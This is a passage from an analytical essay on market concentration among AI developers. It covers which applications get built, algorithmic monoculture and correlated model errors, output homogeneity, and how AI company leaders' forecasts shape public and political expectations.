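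Revenue would be the best guide to developers' incentives, but little public data breaks it down by application. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) puts Claude Code's annualised revenue at more than $2.5 billion in February 2026, about 18% of Anthropic's $14 billion. Coding's total share must be higher, because other companies also pay to use Claude in their coding assistants.

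Aubakirova and colleagues also found that developers' models serve different uses. Programming and technology made up more than 80% of Claude's tokens on OpenRouter. Role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's. Google's models had a broader mix, with about 10% on science and 5% on law and policy. Having several suppliers may well widen the range of uses, although price could also explain some of this, since people who chat for fun have reason to pick a cheap model. In the week of 19 October 2026, DeepSeek received 26.5% of OpenRouter requests and Anthropic 5.5%, but these newer figures have no breakdown by use, so they can't settle the question.

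"Science" on OpenRouter is also narrower than it sounds. About 80% of the tokens in that category concerned machine learning and AI.

### When profit points the wrong way

The most profitable applications aren't necessarily the ones that do the most good. Economists who study directed technical change ask why inventors improve one kind of technology instead of another. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu argues that markets can systematically favor the wrong technologies.

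A developer's profit depends on the size of the market and on the margin, the share of the price left after costs. Suppose a developer has the staff to improve only one of two products. A tool for insurance claims would bring in $100 million a year at a 40% margin, for a profit of $40 million. A tool for nurses would bring in $150 million a year at a 20% margin, for a profit of $30 million. The developer improves the claims tool, although customers would spend more on the nurses' tool. If the nurses' tool also prevented infections among people who never paid for it, the developer would have no reason to count that benefit either.

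The mistake can grow over time. A better claims tool attracts more customers, which makes the next improvement to it more profitable too.

Acemoglu thinks distortions of this sort, including those caused by taxes, have pushed industry too far towards automation. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25.5% to 33.5% and software and equipment at only about 5%. If a worker does a task for $100 and a machine does it for $110, the worker is cheaper before tax. But with a 25% tax on the worker and a 5% tax on the machine, the employer would pay $125 for the worker and $115.50 for the machine, and so buys the machine. The tax difference creates demand for a technology with a higher real cost, which gives inventors a reason to supply it.

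The argument applies fairly easily to AI agents, because an employer can compare the cost of an agent with a salary. It is harder to pitch the benefit of a tool that makes a nurse slightly better at noticing when a patient is getting worse. Still, Acemoglu's estimates come from other industries and depend on rough figures for markups and harms to third parties, so they don't establish how large the distortion is for language models.

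### Replacing workers or assisting them

People often argue that a general-purpose model can both assist workers and replace them. A lawyer can use Claude to check an argument, and the lawyer's employer can use the same model to avoid hiring a junior lawyer. An inventor who builds a welding robot has mostly decided in advance which of these it will do, but a developer who trains a language model leaves much of that decision to customers.

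The Economic Index gives some support to the more hopeful view. Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn in conversations about better-paid work as in those about the worst-paid work, but users also took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic reads this as closer to assistance than replacement, since people stayed involved in the most valuable tasks.

The evidence on agents looks less reassuring. When people wrote a blog post with Claude in chat or Cowork, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, but the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. If products keep moving from chat to agents, evidence from chat will become less useful for understanding how people work.

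Anthropic also linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their usage. Of these users, 57% felt that AI had made their skills more valuable, and those who handed over whole tasks most often were the most optimistic about their own pay and job prospects. But more than a third thought a junior colleague was more than 60% likely to lose their job within a year. The sample isn't representative, as Anthropic acknowledges, and someone who had already lost a job to AI might no longer be using Claude at work.

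Even an agent that works alone doesn't always replace anyone. Suppose a scheduling program would be worth $5,000 to a small clinic, but a programmer would charge $20,000 to build it. If an agent builds it for $500, the clinic gets software it would never have hired anyone to make. The same agent might replace a programmer at a software company. Whether coding agents mostly replace programmers or mostly produce additional software therefore depends on how much of their work people would otherwise have been paid to do, and none of the usage data measure that.

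The clinic's program is also an example of a niche product made possible by lower coding costs. This may be the best defence of developers' focus on code, because a good coding agent lets other people build what the developers ignore. In Anthropic's March data, the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai fell from 24% of conversations to 19% in three months, which may be a slight sign of such broadening. But almost every task in the sample had appeared in earlier samples, so use spread more evenly over familiar tasks without reaching many new ones. However, a classifier would probably label the clinic's program as ordinary software work, so the data would miss the variety that the defence predicts.

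### Small languages and the diseases of poor countries

Cheap coding helps less where customers have little money or the model works badly. Both problems can affect less-spoken languages. Aubakirova and colleagues found that English made up 83% of OpenRouter's tokens, although fewer than one in five people speak it. Accounts with billing addresses in Africa, where nearly a fifth of the world's people live, used 0.46%. A 2025 edition of Anthropic's index put Nigeria's use of Claude at 0.2 times what its population would suggest, and India's at 0.27 times.

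These figures measure use, and low use has many causes, including income, internet access and the habit of writing to a coding tool in English. The trend is also unclear. OpenAI reports that many countries in Latin America and Africa are catching up in ChatGPT messages per person. But Anthropic found that Claude use became more concentrated, with the top 20 countries' share of population-adjusted use rising from 45% to 48% between its last two comparisons.

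Language can also raise the cost of serving someone. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa et al., 2023) found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. A tutoring service that spent $1 a month on tokens for each English-speaking pupil might then have spent up to $15 for a pupil who spoke the worst-served language, and whose family was probably poorer. Developers can fix much of this. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, it reported that a sample sentence in Gujarati needed 4.4 times fewer tokens than before.

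Large companies have done a lot for small languages. In 2024 Google added 110 languages to Google Translate, with more than 614 million speakers between them, and said one of its large language models had helped. A start-up would have struggled to justify adding most of those languages, but Google already had the model and the users. Translation is only one product, though, and a farmer in Malawi can't use it to find out what is wrong with their maize.

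Drug development shows that competition can do little for patients who can't pay. Many large companies develop drugs, yet *The drug and vaccine landscape for neglected diseases (2000–11)* (Pedrique et al., 2013) found that only 37 of the 850 new medical products approved from 2000 to 2011, or 4%, were for neglected diseases such as malaria, tuberculosis and sleeping sickness. Of the 336 drugs with a new active ingredient, only four, about 1%, were for these diseases.

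AI can lower the cost of finding a drug, but it does less to lower the cost of testing it on people. Suppose a treatment would earn $50 million, finding it costs $100 million and trials cost $200 million. Even if AI made the search free, a company would still lose $150 million. But if a charity paid for the trials, a free search would turn a $50 million loss into a $50 million profit. AI tools are therefore much more useful for diseases whose treatments would earn little when someone else pays for the trials.

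### Proteins and hurricanes

One such tool, AlphaFold, came from Google DeepMind, part of one of the most dominant technology companies. It predicts the shapes of proteins, which helps researchers see where a drug might attach. Working out a single shape in the laboratory could take months or years. By 2022 Google DeepMind and a European public research institute had put more than 200 million predicted structures online for anyone to use. Many are of proteins from parasites and bacteria that commercial drug companies have little reason to study.

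Google has been more restrictive with AlphaFold 2's successor. It announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 without releasing the code, and offered a website that limited use and barred commercial work. Meanwhile, a sister company, Isomorphic Labs, was using the technology to design drugs. Academic researchers got the code six months later. Around the same time, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, a similar model that companies could also use freely. Google's monopoly on the best method was brief, partly because a university could afford to build a rival. It would be much harder for a university to build a rival to a frontier language model.

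Hurricane forecasting is a more recent case. AFP (2026), in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, reports that the US National Hurricane Center ranks a Google DeepMind model among its best tools. On average, the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, which gives people about an extra day to prepare. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compared the model with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well. The comparison covers only part of one season, so the 30% could shrink.

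These cases are a serious challenge to people who fear concentration, because a company with thin margins and many rivals might never have paid for either project. But Google built on data that others had collected. AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 structures that scientists had gathered over decades, largely with public money, and a regular contest scored its predictions on proteins whose shapes nobody had yet published. Weather agencies likewise supplied decades of records, and a hurricane forecast can be checked within days. Public bodies can do this kind of work too. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its own AI forecasting model since 2025.

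Solutions to both problems were easy to check, as they are in coding, and plenty of free data was available. Large laboratories seem likely to keep choosing public problems of that kind and to pass over those that would first require years of data collection in clinics or fields.

### Why a use is missing

A product may be missing for reasons other than a lack of competition. To tell whether this is so, it helps to compare what customers would pay for the product with what it would cost if many suppliers competed to sell the AI it uses.

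Suppose the AI for a tutoring service would cost $40 per pupil each year in a competitive market, but the few developers who sell a good enough model charge $75. Families who would pay $60 miss out because there are too few suppliers. Those who could pay only $10 would need a subsidy under any market structure. Suppliers can also shut out the $60 families by charging an access fee or refusing to sell.

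More applications become viable as the cost of AI falls. If it dropped by 80%, roughly the fall in the OECD's price index, the competitive price would be $8 and the $10 families could have their tutor too, provided the developers passed the saving on. Over the past few years, cheaper models have probably helped poor users more than an extra supplier would have. But prices fell partly because of new suppliers, especially those with open-weight models.

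By this test, most neglected-disease drugs and many products in small languages are missing because too few people can pay for them. The Yoruba tutor in the earlier example is a different case, because its customers would have covered its costs but lost out to customers who paid more while compute was scarce. Having few suppliers is more likely to block a product that needs a frontier model, has customers who would pay a fair price, and competes with something its supplier sells. Open-weight models can fill some of the gaps that large suppliers leave, as they did in role-play. About 15% of OpenRouter's role-play tokens involved adult content, which the largest American developers have often restricted, and users who wanted it could turn to open-weight models whose developers didn't stop them. A hospital that needs the best available model for an unusual diagnosis has fewer alternatives.

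## Do products built on the same few models become alike?

Even when a niche product does get built, it may differ little from its competitors, so a market with thousands of sellers may offer little real choice. A tutoring app, a legal assistant and a customer service bot that all run on Claude share its mistakes, much of its style and its rules about what to refuse. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting one crop over a large area, where a single disease can ruin the whole harvest.

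Hiring is the usual example. Suppose ten employers screen applicants with software, and each wrongly rejects a good candidate 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that all ten reject the same good candidate is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they share one model, the probability is one in ten. The average number of wrongful rejections is the same, but with a shared model every employer wrongly rejects the same people.

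Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that employers with jobs to fill will hire somebody. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten end up without one, whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. When employers share an algorithm, the runner-up at one employer moves to the top of the list at the next, because the first choice has been hired. The example is therefore more informative about who loses out than about how many do. It fits lending better, because a bank can approve everyone who passes its threshold. Human recruiters' errors aren't independent either. Recruiters tend to overrate attractive applicants and underrate those with foreign accents, so a candidate could face the same bias ten times without any software.

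### When a better tool gives worse results

A shared tool can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than what each firm used before. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) for two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself, independently of its rival, or use a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

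In this example, which uses invented numbers, one of three candidates is excellent and the other two would add nothing. A firm's own review ranks the excellent candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The algorithm ranks that candidate first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate.

| The firm uses | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses its own review |
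|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | 42.5% | 50.5% |
| Its own review | 40.5% | 44.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and each has a 42.5% chance of hiring the excellent candidate. If both had kept their own reviews, each would have had a 44% chance. The chance that one of them hires the excellent candidate therefore falls from 88% to 85%. When the firms share a ranking that puts a weak candidate first, the second firm gets the excellent candidate only if that candidate is next on the list. If the second firm does its own review instead, it has another chance to identify the excellent candidate.

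Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, no matter how accurate the firms' own reviews are, some more accurate algorithm produces this result if two conditions hold. One is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The other is that a firm that hires second does better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

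The loss isn't necessarily large. In the example it disappears once the algorithm puts the excellent candidate first more than 76% of the time. Hedden and Raghavan cite a later result that when firms can choose among several ranking tools, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one they reach, and usually the gap is much smaller. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

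A shared algorithm can even be the best option if it pools enough independent information. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms did best when they shared an average of all their separate estimates. They did nearly as well when each used its own estimate, and worst when they shared one ordinary algorithm. But averaging requires separate estimates, which are difficult to produce if every firm starts from the same language model.

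### Do rival models make the same mistakes?

Using different models helps only if their errors differ. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using existing answers to two large sets of multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Question set | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
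|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed with each other more, as did models with the same basic design. But more accurate models made mistakes that were more alike, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that pattern continues, better models will make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors will be common to several models.

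The chance figures are correct only if all wrong answers are equally tempting, which is rarely true. Suppose 80% of people who get a question wrong choose the same plausible answer, and the rest split evenly between two others. Two people who both get it wrong will then agree 66% of the time, even if neither has influenced the other.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both sets of answers, adjusting for the difficulty of each question and answer choice. Much of the apparent similarity disappeared, and for some pairs of models it reversed. In the Hugging Face data, some similarity remained and seemed to depend on who had built the models. The Helm result is harder to interpret because a weakness shared by all the models in a sample can look like question difficulty in the analysis. Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the Helm models were independent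 or too alike for the test to work.

When every model wrongly rejects someone, the harm to that person is the same whether the cause was shared training or an easy mistake to make. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate résumés, then simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. Three quarters of applicants would get no interviews if all the employers used the same model, compared with about 0.3% if 20 employers each chose applicants at random. When the 20 employers each picked one of the language models at random, about 20% of applicants still got no interviews. Some of them were presumably unsuitable for the job, so the 20% isn't an error rate.

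### Do they have the same ideas?

Similarity may matter more in the many uses of AI where there is no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They reported detailed results for 25 of the models. They compared answers using software that converts texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. A similarity score near 0 means two texts are unrelated, and 1 means they match.

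Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases. Most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that such scores are less alarming than they look. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity of unrelated answers as a reference point, but any two sensible answers to the same request will score well above that. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8.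 Pairs of answers in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. The original study also had no human answers for comparison, and people have themselves compared time to a river since antiquity.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared people's answers to 390 requests in 13 languages with those of 23 open-weight models. Average similarity was 0.657 between answers from different people, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.857 between repeated answers from one model. Using different models instead of one therefore closed a little over half of the gap between a single model and a group of people. The human answers were about a quarter as long as the models', which could affect the comparison, although a check with shortened texts barely changed the gap between people and a single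 model. In Basque, people's answers were more alike than those of different models.

Whether rival models are converging depends on the measure. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. In one task, the models suggested unusual uses for everyday objects, and the average distance between rival companies' answers (1 minus their similarity) fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On Jiang and colleagues' requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32.

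Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, found a similar trend when they scored whole answers. Between 2024 and 2026, the distance between models from five open-weight families fell by 10%. But when they matched answers sentence by sentence, the distance rose by 9.6%, and this measure tracked people's judgements of meaning more closely. Rival models may be converging on broad themes while differing more in the details. Individual models also became more repetitive.

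Another comparison points more clearly to convergence. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, measured agreement among models from 11 vendors and among human readers. Two readers scored 0.040 on the paper's agreement scale, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.203 with each other. Agreement between two models rose from 0.056 for models from 2024 to 0.178 for models from 2026. The smallest models agreed no more than people did, so the newest and largest models account for much of the higher agreement.

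### Why rivals' models resemble each other

Developers draw on much of the same public text and train their models in similar ways. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists three likely causes of similarity: the same basic network design, the same initial task of predicting the next word, and overlapping methods for adjusting the model afterwards. Models also learn from one another's outputs and can pick up one another's habits, either from synthetic text or from AI-written web pages that end up in a rival's training data. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and synthetic text as explanations but tested neither, partly because companies keep their training data secret.

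The evidence is more direct for preference training, in which a model learns to produce the kind of answer that raters prefer. Qiu and colleagues followed two openly documented models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through their training. The distance between the two models' answers fell from 0.252 after they had learned from example answers to 0.172 after preference training. Both models come from the Allen Institute for AI, so shared methods or data may explain part of the fall.

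Preference training could make products alike even if developers never copied each other. Suppose 55% of raters prefer a warm answer and 45% prefer a blunt one. A developer that wants to please the most people will train its model to be warm, and so will every rival that asks similar raters. The 45% then get the style they like less from every company. Jiang and colleagues found that automated scoring systems, which stand in for raters during training, matched people's ratings least well where people disagreed.

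### Would more developers bring more variety?

If rival models resemble one another, a policy that adds developers may add little variety. Suppose each model in the ten-employer example still wrongly rejects 10% of good candidates, but 6% are rejected by every model because of a shared weakness, and the other 4% are rejected by each model independently. With one shared model, every employer rejects the same 10% of good candidates. With two models, the share rejected by every employer falls to about 6.2%, and with ten it is 6.0%, so nearly all the benefit comes from the second model. Removing the remaining 6% would take a model with different weaknesses.

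Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation fits this pattern. Employers using different models from one company shut out somewhat more applicants than employers choosing from all 20 models, but this increase was small compared with the increase when every employer used the same model. Employers could therefore get much of the benefit of variety from a single company's models. In another simulation, where each employer filled one job, they hired the best people when they used the newest model from each company. Those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly selected models, but the newest models were also more accurate. A regulator that pushed employers towards weaker models for the sake of variety could therefore make hiring worse.

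Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, is more optimistic about competition. If ten companies use AI to write advertisements, the one with an unusual advertisement stands out, so companies have a reason to look for models that differ from their rivals'. Raghavan tested the idea by having models play Scattergories, a word game that rewards correct, unique answers. On this view, similarity is unlikely to last in competitive markets. But the argument depends on customers rewarding difference, and a patient who wants a test result explained has no reason to want a unique explanation. In Patel and colleagues' data, rivals' answers also grew more alike as the number of developers rose sharply.

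### Can builders and users restore the differences?

Two products that run on the same model can behave differently. A company can give the model its own instructions, fine-tune it (train it further on the company's own examples) or let each user set a style. Instructions are the cheapest of these, and Schaeffer and colleagues tested five on 15 models, including one telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the answers measurably more varied. Among answers that could be sorted by idea, the share giving the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the most effective instructions. The number of ideas, weighted by how often each appeared, rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could be chance. The instructions seem to have spread the answers more evenly across ideas without clearly adding new ones.

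Fine-tuning may leave many shared errors in place. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier evidence that when different organisations build on one underlying model, the same people are more likely to be shut out by all of them. In Kim and colleagues' Hugging Face data, having the same basic design raised agreement on wrong answers by about 8 percentage points. That increase is modest compared with the roughly 40% agreement between two models of average accuracy with different designs and developers. To avoid the shared errors, a builder would have to identify them and fine-tune against them specifically.

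Personal settings may do more to keep writing styles different. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writers who use either one shared assistant or personalised ones. In an invented example, two writers start at 0 and 100 on a scale of formality, and each moves halfway towards what the assistant suggests. A shared assistant that suggests the average, 50, moves them to 25 and 75, which halves the distance between them. Personalised assistants that give 80% weight to the writer's own style and 20% to the average would suggest 10 and 90, moving the writers to 5 and 95.

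How alike products become also depends on which decisions people leave to the AI. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) studied Kaggle, a site that runs data science contests, and found that AI assistants seemed to make contestants' code look more alike while their approaches to the problems stayed diverse. It warns that approaches are more likely to converge when people let the AI choose the strategy as well. Agents make that easier because a person can give one prompt and leave the rest to the model.

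## How do AI companies' public statements shape what people expect?

Investors, engineers and governments have to decide which kinds of AI to support before anyone knows which will work, so they rely on forecasts. Many of the best-known forecasts come from the heads of companies that build frontier models. These executives know more than most people about what their models can do, but they also need to persuade investors and sell products.

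If enough people act on a forecast, it becomes more likely to come true, and the alternatives may become less likely. A few AI companies could therefore narrow the range of possible futures simply because people believe their forecasts.

### How a forecast can help itself come true

Sociologists of expectations study how forecasts affect the present, whether or not they come true. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes how people use promises about a technology to attract resources and coordinate their work. Governments may then fund the technology or write policy around it, which gives others more reason to invest.

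Whether this harms rival technologies depends on where the resources come from. In an example with invented numbers, methods A and B look equally promising. A method that receives x billion dollars has an x/(x + 7.5) chance of working, and the two methods succeed or fail independently. A famous executive then predicts that A will change the world.

| What the forecast does | Spending on A and B | A works | B works | At least one works |
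|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $5bn and $5bn | 40% | 40% | 64% |
| Moves money from B to A | $9bn and $1bn | 55% | 12% | 60% |
| Attracts new money to A | $9bn and $5bn | 55% | 40% | 73% |

A forecast that moves money from method B to method A makes A more likely to work, but it nearly eliminates B and slightly lowers the chance that any method works. A forecast that attracts new money to A leaves B unchanged. Both have probably happened in AI. Excitement about language models brought new investors to the field, and some of them may have later funded alternatives such as Yann LeCun's AMI Labs. But nobody can quickly produce more experienced engineers or advanced chips, so a popular forecast can take these from other methods even while total funding grows.

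It is hard to tell afterwards whether a forecast came true because it was perceptive or because the technology it favored was well funded. If A works, people will probably credit the technology and forget that it had nine times as much money as B. According to Brown and Michael, people commonly explain a technology's success by its own properties and revise their memories of what they expected to fit what happened.

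A technology can also disappoint even when people believe in it and fund it. Brown and Michael's main example is xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. It promised a convenient supply of organs, but researchers had to worry about rejection and diseases crossing from animals to people. Other areas of medicine have also swung between revolutionary promises and despair, and failed promises have sometimes badly damaged a whole field's reputation. But a disappointing technology can still make progress later. Surgeons first transplanted a gene-edited pig kidney into a living patient in 2024, two decades after the article appeared.

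*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses the term "deep hype" for promises so distant and so large that nobody can check them now, which keeps investment coming for longer than ordinary hype would. Vagueness also makes promises harder to disprove. Insulin has a specific job, so everyone would notice if it failed, but AGI could mean cures, robots or office assistants, and a company whose robot disappoints can talk about cures instead.

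Belsunces Gonçalves makes a theoretical argument and doesn't measure whether vaguer promises raise more money. The argument also fits some developers less well than it used to, because OpenAI and Anthropic now earn tens of billions of dollars a year and their investors can check sales as well as promises.

### Whose picture of the future?

A sociotechnical imaginary is a widely shared picture of a desirable future that a technology is expected to bring. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who developed the concept, defined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". They first used the concept to compare countries, including the United States and South Korea, whose governments promoted nuclear power with different ideas of what it would do for the nation.

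Mager and Katzenbach (2021) apply the idea to digital technology in *Future imaginaries in the making and governing of digital technology*. They argue that technology companies have taken over much of the work of imagining society's future and have partly absorbed public institutions' ability to govern it. But they also describe imaginaries as multiple and contested, so people can reject the future a company promotes.

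A chief executive's essay is therefore only an attempt to create an imaginary. In June 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman posted *The Gentle Singularity* on his blog. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) puts its readership at nearly 600,000. Even if every reader were a US adult, that would be about one US adult in 450. Most people who have picked up Altman's ideas must have got them from journalists, politicians, colleagues or the products themselves.

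*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two earlier essays, one by Altman and one by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published within weeks of each other in late 2024. Altman's is about 1,000 words long and full of confident predictions, while Amodei's is ten times as long and much more hedged. Barkett finds the same four moves in both. Each author declines the role of prophet but then predicts humanity's future, presents AGI as the next step in history, admits to risks within an optimistic story, and makes companies like his own seem essential without describing them as businesses.

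Barkett argues that competitors have good reasons to sound different, so these similarities probably come from the position the two companies share. Two essays are thin evidence for that, and Barkett accepts that imitation and common market pressures could explain some of the resemblance. Close reading also can't show whether the essays persuaded anyone.

Much of this vision of AI's future is also older than the companies. Fortune (2026) traces the popularity of the term "singularity" to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicted in 2005 that AI would reach human-level intelligence around 2029 and that people and computers would essentially merge around 2045. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "intelligence explosion" of self-improving machines in the 1960s. OpenAI and Anthropic later brought these ideas funding, products and a much larger audience.

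### What companies treat as settled

Between June 2025 and January 2026, the heads of four companies published visions of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They agree more about whether it is coming than about what it should be for.

| Author | Treated as settled | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | Rapid progress has begun and will keep accelerating | The broad limits on how people may use AI |
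| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Superintelligence is in sight | What people will direct it towards |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | AI is on the way to superintelligence | Which kind to build, and how far to trade capability for control |
| Amodei, Anthropic | AI's abilities are rising steadily | When powerful AI will arrive, and how well people will handle it |

Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* opens by declaring that "the takeoff has started". It suggests first solving the alignment problem, which means making sure AI acts on what people really want, and then making superintelligence cheap and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". Society gets to set the "broad bounds" within which people use superintelligence, but Altman doesn't suggest that society might choose something else instead.

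Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, by Zuckerberg, calls the purpose of superintelligence "an open question". Zuckerberg criticises others in the industry for wanting to automate all valuable work centrally and leave people living on a dole. Meta would instead give everyone a personal assistant for their own goals. This vision also suits Meta's products, since Zuckerberg expects people to spend less time on productivity software and more on creating and connecting, with glasses becoming one of their main computing devices.

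*Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) proposes a bigger change in direction, toward systems for specific domains and away from a single system that can improve itself endlessly for whatever purpose it eventually arrives at. Suleyman's company post *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* asks what kind of AI the world really wants. In an interview reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025), Suleyman said that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission". Microsoft will add a new direction to the industry if it puts most of its research money into domain-specific systems, but it will have changed only its message if it mainly trains another general chatbot.

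Amodei's (2026) essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is the gloomiest of the four. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, considers it more valuable for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei writes that powerful AI could be one to two years away or "considerably further out". He is much more certain that it will come, and calls it untenable to stop AI or slow it substantially because other companies or countries would build it anyway.

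AI developers haven't agreed on how fast the technology should advance. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) said that safety research could inform whether the whole field should slow down as AI gets closer to improving itself. In the same post, OpenAI asked for minimal extra regulation of models at roughly today's level and objected to a patchwork of 50 state laws.

These visions partly support both sides of the argument about concentration. Four large companies have publicly disagreed about the purpose of AI, which is more variety than critics usually acknowledge. But they disagree about how to use superintelligence or which kind to build. None of the four visions is of a future with cheap, modest tools for schools and clinics and no superintelligence.

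### Have their forecasts come true?

Company leaders sometimes attach dates to their predictions, which lets others check them. The table lists five prominent examples and their status in early December 2026.

| Forecast | Made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk of xAI: AI smarter than the smartest human, probably in 2025 | April 2024 | Missed |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all within a year | March 2025 | Too early for the industry as a whole |
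| Altman: systems that can work out novel insights, likely in 2026 | June 2025 | Hit |
| OpenAI: "very small discoveries" in 2026, more significant ones from 2028 | November 2025 | Too cautious |
| Altman: robots that do tasks in the real world, possibly in 2027 | June 2025 | Not yet due |

Musk's prediction is the most clearly wrong. In November 2025, OpenAI said the best systems could beat the smartest people in some very hard competitions but were still uneven and had serious weaknesses.

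Amodei's forecast is harder to judge because he didn't specify whose code he meant. In October 2025 he said it had come true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers, but it was plainly wrong for programmers in general, because AI's share of code was growing more slowly than he predicted. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that a year later AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

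OpenAI made the opposite mistake and predicted too little. In September 2026, ten months after saying it expected very small discoveries, it published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes who deserves credit for the method, which matters when counting novel insights, but the discovery was not very small. AI companies therefore don't always exaggerate, even when they have commercial reasons to promise more, as OpenAI did.

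Five forecasts can't establish a success rate, and these five were easy to find because people remember striking predictions. A fair test would collect every dated forecast from each company before the outcomes were known, and score the critics' forecasts the same way.

Unlike weather forecasters, AI companies can also often help make their forecasts true. OpenAI, for example, has predicted discoveries and could assign thousands of agents to a famous problem. When a developer predicts what its own models will do next year, it is partly announcing where its compute will go.

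Many important forecasts can't be checked at all. Amodei said that powerful AI could arrive in two years but could also take longer, so he would be right whether it took two years or twenty. His hedge is honest because nobody knows the date, but readers and investors may remember only the two years.

### Who repeats the message

Politicians seem to forget hedges too. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recordings. At the first hearing, Altman said he hoped OpenAI's tools would one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but that current systems couldn't do these things. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

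Leach found three recurring ideas: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it to protect American values. Each made some policies look unreasonable. Blumenthal said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", comparing the industry to a gold rush. Two witnesses at that hearing, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter asking for one. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators that the AI genie was already out of the bottle. IBM's Christina Montgomery asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The head of a start-up that detects faked media warned against copying China's state-driven approach.

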